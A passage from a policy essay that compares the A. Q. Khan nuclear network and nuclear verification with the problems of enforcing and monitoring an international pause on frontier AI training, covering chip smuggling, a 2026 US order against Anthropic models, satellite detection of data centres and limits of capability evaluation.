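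Khan's buying network gradually became a selling network. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, draws on *Nuclear Black Markets*, a dossier that he edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. He counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did business with Khan, and describes a loose web in which some of them started deals on their own. Three governments are known to have bought from it:

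| Buyer | Period | Main purchases | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to mid-1990s | Centrifuge drawings, sample parts, two containers of used centrifuges | About $3 million for the containers |
| North Korea | 1990s to early 2000s | Nearly two dozen centrifuges | Disputed; perhaps missile technology |
| Libya | 1997–2003 | Centrifuges, parts for thousands more, uranium gas, bomb drawings | Up to about $100 million |

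These figures are uncertain. The total for Libya is a common press estimate, and the number of centrifuges for North Korea comes from the 2006 memoir of Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president.

The most detailed official account of the trade is a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). Much of it repeats what B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and Khan's main middleman, told the police, and Tahir had good reason to play down his part. He said he shipped the two containers to Iran through Dubai in 1994 or 1995, and an Iranian paid for them with two briefcases of cash. He also said Libya made its first approach at a meeting in Istanbul in 1997.

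Libya wanted a whole enrichment plant, so the network had to start manufacturing. Tahir placed an order worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million) with Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian factory with about 30 staff. The factory sent 14 types of component to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. On 4 October 2003 officials searched the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers of parts bound for Libya.

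The Malaysian police concluded that the factory's managers did not know what they were making. The government had an interest in that finding, because the prime minister's son was the biggest shareholder in the parent company, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. But the finding is plausible, since Malaysia's nuclear experts studied photographs of the parts and could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge.

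Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Courts were fairly lenient with his partners too. Fitzpatrick found that only a few of the about 40 people whom governments or the press had linked to the network were in prison in 2007. A German court sentenced one engineer to five and a half years in prison in 2008. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted three members of one family, who had also worked for the CIA, but none of them had to return to prison.

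### What the Pakistani state knew

Khan said in his confession that the government had not authorised any of his network's activities. In 2008 he took this back and told reporters that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Pakistan denied this claim and never let American officials or the IAEA question him in person.

Fitzpatrick treats the Pakistani state's involvement as a matter of degree. The state authorised and paid for Khan's purchases for its own programme, though it left him free to choose his suppliers. The sales to Libya were almost entirely private. A 1990 offer to Iraq, which led to no deal, also looks private, but the evidence is thin.

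It is harder to tell whether Khan's dealings with Iran and North Korea were private or state-directed. Henry Rowen, a senior Pentagon official in 1990, later said that Pakistan's army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, had warned him that year that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran if American support stopped. Beg denied it. In the 1990s, Pakistan was also buying missiles from North Korea while Khan was supplying the North Koreans with centrifuges. Some senior Pakistani officers probably knew about at least the North Korean deal, but nobody has shown that a Pakistani government decided on it.

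### Resolution 1540

Members of the NPT had promised not to help other countries get the bomb, but many had no law to stop a private citizen from doing so. The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* on 28 April 2004 to close that gap. It requires every state to outlaw the making, buying and trading of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, to guard and account for the relevant materials, and to control their export. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution also binds India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT.

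Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the Council did not adopt the resolution easily. India and Pakistan objected that fifteen countries were making law for everyone else, although Pakistan, then a Council member, voted in favour. Fitzpatrick regretted that the resolution set no common standard for export controls, and found in 2007 that only a handful of countries were enforcing theirs properly. Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010. In July 2025 it used that law to require permits for sending American AI chips on to other countries.

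The Security Council could pass a resolution like Resolution 1540 against private AI training, if none of its five permanent members vetoed it. That could quickly extend a pause to countries that had not signed up. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which would exclude a company that trained large models with its government's permission. A resolution with the same definition would therefore do little against a holdout state, though it would be useful against smugglers and rogue companies.

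### A centrifuge dealer and an AI company

Khan was valuable to his customers because he had knowledge that few others would sell. Knowledge of how to train large models is spread among thousands of researchers at about a dozen companies, and much of the basic science is public. Fitzpatrick thinks Khan made it much easier to build a bomb by putting centrifuge designs on computer disks. Someone with those disks still had to build and operate a plant. A trained model is also a set of files, but it is the finished product, and someone who stole it would need chips to run it.

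Hardware is easier to control in AI than in the nuclear case. Khan's suppliers could sell him parts that looked as if they belonged in an oil refinery, while an advanced AI chip is easy to recognise and comes from very few manufacturers. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control in its contest with China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from such controls, but the small number of chipmakers supports the point.

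Khan's customers were a few governments that wanted secrecy as much as he did, whereas an AI company sells to the public, which brings in far more money and makes the company hard to hide.

The most important factor is what the seller can do alone. Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology and at least one bomb design, but it could not produce a weapon. Each customer still had to enrich the uranium and build the bomb, which gave other governments time. Iran bought its first drawings in 1987 and has no known bomb 39 years later. In 2007, Fitzpatrick thought Libya might have had a bomb by then if it had continued its program. That seems to overestimate Libya's progress, since much of its equipment was still in crates and it lacked rotors, the hardest part of a centrifuge to make. An AI company doesn't need a customer to finish the work. It trains the model itself, so if the model is dangerous,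 the danger may begin before the company sells anything.

Khan's government could also protect him while denying that it knew what he was doing. He ran his laboratory with little supervision and could ship what he sold in a few containers or aircraft. No government could credibly deny knowing about a frontier training run on its territory. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP on H100s would draw roughly 360 megawatts, about as much as 300,000 American homes.

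### Smuggled chips

AI chip smugglers resemble Khan's middlemen more closely. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over the largest known scheme, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went illegally to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The $510 million alone is 150 times the value of the Malaysian factory's order for Libya.

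One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Another, Wally Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The third was still a fugitive in March.

More cases have followed. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner whom prosecutors accuse of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions and a new US rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to five countries.

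Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, which it describes as an extrapolation from known cases (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It starts with cases that add up to almost 300,000, adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and compares the result with a separate estimate based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. It assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, which explains much of the width of its range.

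Two later studies also suggest that the trade is large. Epoch AI found in September that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how countries record trade could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, thinks its count is almost certainly too low, because it covers only six months and includes only chips that the documents mention by name.

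Smuggling on this scale could substantially help a holdout. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers had the computing power of about 141,000 H100s. If one buyer had received them all, it could have performed 10^26 FLOP in three weeks and 10^27 in about seven months. But some may never have reached China, and dealers there often sell a few hundred chips at a time to different companies.

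The smugglers still depend on the destination country's government tolerating the trade. Selling these chips is legal inside China, Epoch AI notes, though exporting them there without a licence breaks American law. Pakistan was in a similar position after Khan's arrest. Exporters could not sell it nuclear technology while it stayed outside the treaties, and according to Dawn, Fitzpatrick told reporters in 2007 that its weapons programme still relied partly on illicit supplies. A pause that cut off hardware to a holdout would create similar demand for smuggled hardware.

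### Stopping a company at home

In June 2026 the US government showed how fast it can act against a developer. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals in any country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched them off that same day. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

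The government has never published the order. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to block chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never on anything like this scale.

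The suspension lasted 18 days. A 30 June letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) said the models no longer needed a licence. By then, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

It took decades to shut down Khan's suppliers, whereas a product with hundreds of millions of users was off the market within hours of a single letter. Big AI developers have offices, bank accounts, stock-market filings and famous managers, so they cannot disappear. The product's withdrawal is good evidence that a government that joined a pause could make its own companies obey.

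The order is weaker evidence about training, because it restricted who could use two finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. Export law governs who may receive a technology, and it probably would not let the government stop an American company from training a model in the United States with American staff. A pause lasting years would need a proper statute, with published reasons and a way to appeal.

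Muhammad Amir's *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, draws the opposite lesson from June. It argues that capability has already spread too widely to halt, citing Anthropic's claim that rival models could find the same flaws. But Washington had restricted only one company. A pause that applied to every American developer would also stop that company's domestic rivals, though not its foreign ones.

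### Moving abroad

A company that did not want to obey could try to leave, and China has already dealt with a case like this. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in July 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026), and Meta then agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese authorities called its two founders to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. On 27 April the Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the sale (The Online Citizen, *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry*, 2026, quoting the order).

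So moving its headquarters did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, because its founders were still Chinese citizens. But Beijing's control was incomplete, since former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office. Manus was also easy to move, because it built its product on other developers' models and needed no vast data centres of its own.

An American frontier developer would find it much harder to move abroad. Anthropic, for example, could not take its rented chips with it. It would need a host country with enough spare chips and electricity, and the best-equipped candidates in the Gulf depend on Washington. Most of its staff, customers and investors would also have to accept a break with the United States. A whole frontier company is very unlikely to emigrate during the first years of a pause.

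Sending only the work abroad is more realistic. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with data to train models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the results home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune (2025). A developer under a pause could do the same in a country that had not joined, if its home country's law applied only to domestic training. US nuclear rules offer a model for preventing this, because they require American citizens and companies to get permission before helping most foreign nuclear programmes, wherever they do the work. With a similar rule for AI, members could keep their own companies from training abroad at frontier scale.

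Individual researchers would be harder to hold back, and some would probably leave for a holdout if the pay were good and the work legal. Khan took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, but they became dangerous because the government there gave him a plant and a budget. A few dozen senior AI researchers who moved to a holdout would likewise need someone else's chips, and they would probably speed up an existing programme.

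### A government that shelters its company

A private developer that stays outside a pause would, by far most likely, do so under a government's protection. A Chinese company that kept training large models after an American halt would almost certainly have Beijing's consent, since a government that can keep two founders from boarding a plane can also close a data centre. The same applies to American companies if Washington stays out of a pause. In both cases the state is the actual holdout, so negotiators would have to deal with its government.

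A government could also join the pause and cheat by quietly letting a favoured company carry on. It could then claim that the company had acted alone, as Pakistan said of Khan. That claim would be much less believable for a frontier training run, which needs so many chips and so much power. It would be more believable for a smaller run, because one just above the 10^24 FLOP cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft could pass for ordinary business computing.

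### Small groups

Small groups without government backing can already download and modify open-weight models. That may be dangerous, but it is far from training at the frontier. With $10 million, a group could rent chips at $2 an hour each and get about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of a 10^27 FLOP run. It would also need a willing cloud company, which under a pause would have to ask what the chips were for.

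A small group is therefore very unlikely to train a frontier model now, but it is well able to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP. As training costs fall, it could afford to train a model that matches today's frontier in a few years. The draft's ban on efficiency research would do little about methods developed in a country that had not joined.

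## Seeing a programme before it succeeds

Other governments can act against a weapons programme only if they learn about it in time. They have often had years to act against nuclear programmes, because a country must build large plants before it can build a bomb. Training a frontier AI model also requires very large buildings. Outsiders can find most of them, but it is much harder for them to tell what the chips inside are doing.

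### What gives away a nuclear programme

Producing the uranium or plutonium is the step that outsiders can notice most easily. Both materials are rare and give off radiation, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out. Enrichment and reprocessing release detectable traces or need large plants, while a country can build the weapon itself in a small laboratory, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Governments therefore look mainly for the plants.

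Satellites photograph construction sites. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories examine for particles of nuclear material. Intelligence agencies watch purchases of specialised equipment and talk to defectors. Much of this evidence is ambiguous, so analysts also look for inconsistent explanations. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large amounts of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said it was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The Syrian agency stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007. The IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a secret reactor.

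### Natanz and Iraq

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is a fairly good example of early discovery. Construction began in 2001, according to Iran Watch, and an exiled opposition group publicly revealed the site eight to 20 months later, in August 2002. Some governments probably knew sooner. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence gave the group its evidence.

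Once analysts knew where to look, they could follow the work in commercial satellite images, as Albright and Hinderstein did in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (2003). IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003. They found 160 finished centrifuges and another 1,000 under construction, according to the encyclopedia entry *Natanz Nuclear Facility*. Later that year, they found particles of highly enriched uranium in their samples. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported parts, and the IAEA later found that most of the evidence supported this. The parts had come from Khan's network.

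Building the plant in secret was not necessarily illegal. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) explained that Iran had no duty to disclose the plant at once if it had not yet put nuclear material through the machines. Many other governments had agreed in the 1990s to tell the IAEA about a new plant six months before construction began, but Iran had refused, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

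Iraq was a much worse failure. It began secret enrichment work in about 1982, and inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991. For most of that time, IAEA inspectors were visiting Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha to check the material Iraq had declared. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then dropped because it wasted so much electricity, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

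Routine inspections uncovered neither Natanz nor Iraq's programme. An informant exposed Natanz, and inspectors found Iraq's programme after Iraq lost a war and was forced to let them in. In 1997 the IAEA responded to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country and take samples. It applies only to states that accept it.

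### What a data centre gives away

The first evidence of an AI programme is usually a purchase. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, notes that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Smuggling leaves gaps in these records, and knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its catalogue of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because the catalogue concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later.

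Construction is easier to follow. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation. American developers usually need an air-quality permit for the generators, and local governments often publish the applications. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat a building can shed, and so how much power its computers can use. For one Google building in Nebraska, it calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

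The method also works in China, which American permit databases don't cover. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the history of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. In June 2025 a satellite image showed coloured streaks on some of the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, and Epoch AI concluded that the first building was running. It dated the start of operations in the second building to May 2026, partly because cars had appeared outside, and in the third to August. The site now has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers.

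People can also reveal a programme. A data centre needs researchers, operators, equipment suppliers and cooling engineers, and any of them may talk. Changes in what they do can also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A group of well-known AI researchers who left their companies and stopped publishing would attract similar attention. Several proposals for checking AI agreements include monitoring where researchers work.

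### How large the biggest sites are

The table combines Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) with its estimates of computing power. It shows the catalogue's five largest sites by power, and Horinger for comparison. The power figures cover the computers but not their cooling.

| Site | Country | Power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | United States | 1,037 | 818,000 |
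| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | United States | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | United States | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | United States | 636 | 769,000 |
| Nusajaya (DayOne) | Malaysia | 473 | 490,000 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | China | 170 | 81,000 |

Each of the top two sites can draw more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents, is larger than Horinger. The world's largest site had 100,000 in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months since.

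A cluster of the size that held the record in 2024 would still be hard to overlook. An H100 uses 0.7 kilowatts. Its share of the other parts in the server and of the cooling roughly doubles that, to about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW,

or as much as about 115,000 American homes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the servers alone at about 130 megawatts. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for networking and cooling, that becomes almost 180 megawatts at full load. But data centres typically use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would be 107 to 142 megawatts.

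The power needed depends on the chips. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 85 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 210 at Horinger's ratio, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. A holdout that had to rely on Chinese chips would therefore need a larger and more visible site for the same work.

### What outsiders cannot see at a known site

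Observers who know a site's size can estimate the most computation it could do alone in a given time. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 26 days, and Horinger would need almost a year. Observers can't tell from size whether either site is doing so.

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, and they give off heat either way. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, makes training and customer use harder to tell apart even for someone with access to the chips, because the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it would for a customer. Outsiders also often don't know which company is using a site. Epoch AI lists no user for the chips at Nusajaya, the fifth-largest site in its catalogue. These gaps would be a serious problem under a pause that let people keep using existing models, since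 large data centres would stay busy for lawful reasons.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to check compliance: security features in the chips that record what they do, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that compare a data centre's power use with the work its operator has declared. They expect all three to be open to circumvention until researchers have done much more work on them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful and argues that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. All the technical methods need equipment inside the data centre or changes to its chips, so the country concerned has to cooperate.

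The quality of a developer's methods is even harder to observe. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. If so, an analyst who misjudges a laboratory's methods by one year will be wrong by a factor of three about what its chips can achieve, compared with an error of a factor of 1.4 in Epoch AI's power estimates.

A developer may also train one model at several sites. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth this requires by a factor of about 100. Analysts can therefore no longer safely judge the largest possible training run by the largest single site, and must also consider a country's total stock of chips.

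### An open holdout need not hide

This searching mainly protects members from cheaters, because a holdout can work in the open. Huawei, for example, held a ceremony at Horinger before the first building went up. Even when the work is open, other countries don't know how close a holdout is to a dangerous model.

That kind of uncertainty can last for decades, as it did with Israel's reactor at Dimona. Construction began in 1958, and the United States had identified the site by the end of 1960. American scientists visited several times in the 1960s but didn't find the underground plant that extracted plutonium. In 1986 a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper, and outside experts sharply raised their estimates of Israel's arsenal.

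*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts verification tools by how much cooperation they need. Satellites and other remote methods need little or none. Inspections need the suspected country's consent, and checks built into chips need rules about hardware. Against a holdout, members can count on only the remote methods. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, Scher and colleagues recognise the need to watch non-members but leave the work to national intelligence agencies, which they expect to do it out of self-interest.

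Remote methods give good warning of a new site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Its records for Stargate UAE begin in June 2025, when the site had no working chips, and Epoch AI expected about 250,000 H100-equivalents there by December 2026. Members would therefore have time to respond if a Gulf state began building data centres to exploit a pause. They would get no warning of this kind about China or the United States, which could start a large training run in buildings they already have.

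### Which technology is easier to monitor

Some critics of a pause argue that AI would be far harder to monitor than nuclear technology, perhaps impossible. Data centres hold military and commercial secrets, so a government that lets foreign inspectors into its reactors might keep them away from the computers its spies use. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and a model gives off no radiation. Intelligence agencies have also spent decades learning to recognise nuclear sites but have little experience with AI training.

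The usual reply is that frontier AI needs enormous amounts of equipment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing hardware is physical and therefore easier to monitor than data or algorithms. It also uses far more power than centrifuges do. A plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on roughly 100 kilowatts, about as much as 70 H100s, while the 100,000-chip cluster above needs 1,400 times as much power. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for members, but the objection about secrets remains because a government would first have to let the inspectors in.

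Each side is right about a different size of cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that. One image-recognition program they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small sample. Their conclusion also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Worldwide, there were probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 megawatts in 2023. That number is manageable, since the IAEA already applies safeguards at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

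A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP but only three days to perform 10^24. If a pause set its cap at 10^27, satellites could probably find nearly every site that could break it alone within a year, and monitoring would be easier than for centrifuges. At the draft's cap of 10^24, much smaller sites could break it too. Members would then depend on sales records, inspections and informants, as in the nuclear case, but with many more buildings to check.

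*Additional Research for Plan A*, a note on the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very unsure. Hiding a project also gets easier as methods improve. If they keep improving threefold a year, a 10,000-chip site that needs eight years today to match a 10^27 FLOP model would, in three years, need only about three and a half months.

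## No test explosion to reveal an AI holdout

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and eight of them made it public by exploding one. Before a test, outsiders may watch a nuclear plant for years without knowing how close its owner is to a bomb. A test proves that the design works, fixes the date by which the state had a working bomb, and gives every government the same fact to respond to at the same time.

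A nuclear test can reveal a bomb that intelligence analysts don't expect for years. The Soviet Union didn't announce its first test, on 29 August 1949, but an American weather plane collected radioactive dust from it five days later, and President Truman told the public about it on 23 September. Three days before he spoke, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

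### How the world detects a test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring system works anyway. According to the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that runs the system, about 90% of the 337 planned facilities are operating. Sixteen are laboratories and the rest are stations of four types:

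| Type | Stations | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Shock waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound waves in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at 40 of them, gases |

Seismic stations matter most for detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so they produce different seismic waves. But a large chemical explosion produces waves much like those of a nuclear one, and only radioactive traces can show that a blast was nuclear. Xenon is especially useful because it doesn't react with rock and can seep out through cracks.

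North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it would test a bomb, and did so six days later. The CTBTO recounts that its monitoring system was only 60% complete, but that more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion. *North Korea's first nuclear test*, from Johnston's Archive, estimates the yield at 0.2 to 1 kiloton (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). The explosion was so small that some observers doubted it was nuclear. Only ten of the forty planned gas detectors were running, none of them near Korea, and the CTBTO did not know whether enough gas would reach them. Two weeks later, the station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, registered extra xenon-133. Wind calculations showed that the reading was consistent with a release from the test.

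The data centre in Vienna sent its analysis to all the states that had signed the treaty, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban*. The UN Security Council did not wait for the xenon evidence, because the seismic signal and North Korea's own announcement were enough. It voted unanimously for sanctions on 14 October, five days after the explosion and a day before reports that American aircraft had found radioactive traces. Sanctions did not make North Korea disarm, but nobody could use doubt about the facts as a reason to delay them.

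### Where the signal fades

A common rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock links seismic magnitude *m* to yield *Y* in kilotons:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y.

For 0.2 to 1 kiloton, it gives magnitudes of about 3.9 to 4.5, close to what stations recorded in 2006. The CTBTO (2026) says its system can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes (a magnitude of about 4.2), roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

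A current dispute concerns a signal well below that limit. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and an American official gave its magnitude as 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. By the rule of thumb, that is an explosion of about five tonnes. But the signal is also consistent with a small earthquake, or with a muffled explosion of nearly 400 tonnes, since a blast in a large underground cavity can look up to about 70 times smaller than it is.

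*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese foreign-policy institute JIIA, describes two statements by the CTBTO. On 6 February the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the organisation's monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, which the CTBTO (2026) described as far below what it can identify. By then, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported, China's ambassador in Vienna had cited the first statement to refute the accusation. Inspectors could examine the ground for evidence, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force.

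### Weapons without a test

Israel and South Africa armed themselves without an acknowledged test. South Africa could do so because it chose the simplest design, which fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. The United States dropped a bomb of that design on Hiroshima without testing it first. Pakistan did test, in 1998, but most analysts think it could have assembled a bomb about ten years earlier. A test therefore shows that a state can build a weapon, but the state may have been able to do so for years.

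South Africa had planned a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed the site, Moscow alerted Washington, and pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the test. South Africa then went on to build six bombs. It had already dismantled them when President F. W. de Klerk first officially acknowledged them, in a speech to parliament in March 1993.

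Israel's silence about its weapons suited Washington. According to later accounts, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding in 1969 that the United States would stop pressing Israel as long as it neither tested a weapon nor declared one.

The most disputed case is a flash over the ocean south of Africa on 22 September 1979. Vela 6911, an American satellite built to spot nuclear tests, recorded the double flash typical of a nuclear explosion in the air, which occurs because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. But the satellite's two light sensors measured different levels of brightness, and American planes found no fallout. A White House panel led by Jack Ruina concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not nuclear and might have come from a tiny meteoroid hitting the satellite. The Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, citing underwater sound. In 2018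 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright added evidence of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep from late 1979.

A nuclear test, most likely Israeli, now seems the better explanation for the 1979 flash. At the time, that conclusion would have been awkward for President Carter, who had just brokered peace between Israel and Egypt. The main evidence came from a single US satellite, so other countries had little they could use to challenge the panel. North Korea's 2006 test was much smaller than most estimates for 1979, but many stations in different countries recorded it, and North Korea claimed it.

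### No line for a model to cross

A nuclear explosion is a sharp event because uranium or plutonium can't sustain a runaway chain reaction until it reaches a certain mass and density. Past that point, the reaction can destroy a city. AI capability rises gradually, and nobody has found a comparable point at which a model becomes dangerous.

A treaty could still set a capability limit and test models against it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Lee (2026) noted in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to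 66 hours. That range would not have shown whether the model exceeded a treaty limit of 20 hours.

Cost is part of the difficulty. If evaluators pay two experts to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, they need 3,200 hours of skilled work before they test any model. They also have to decide what counts as success. In one of METR's newer tasks, models design evaluations and METR's staff judge whether the evaluations are useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of them useful, although METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

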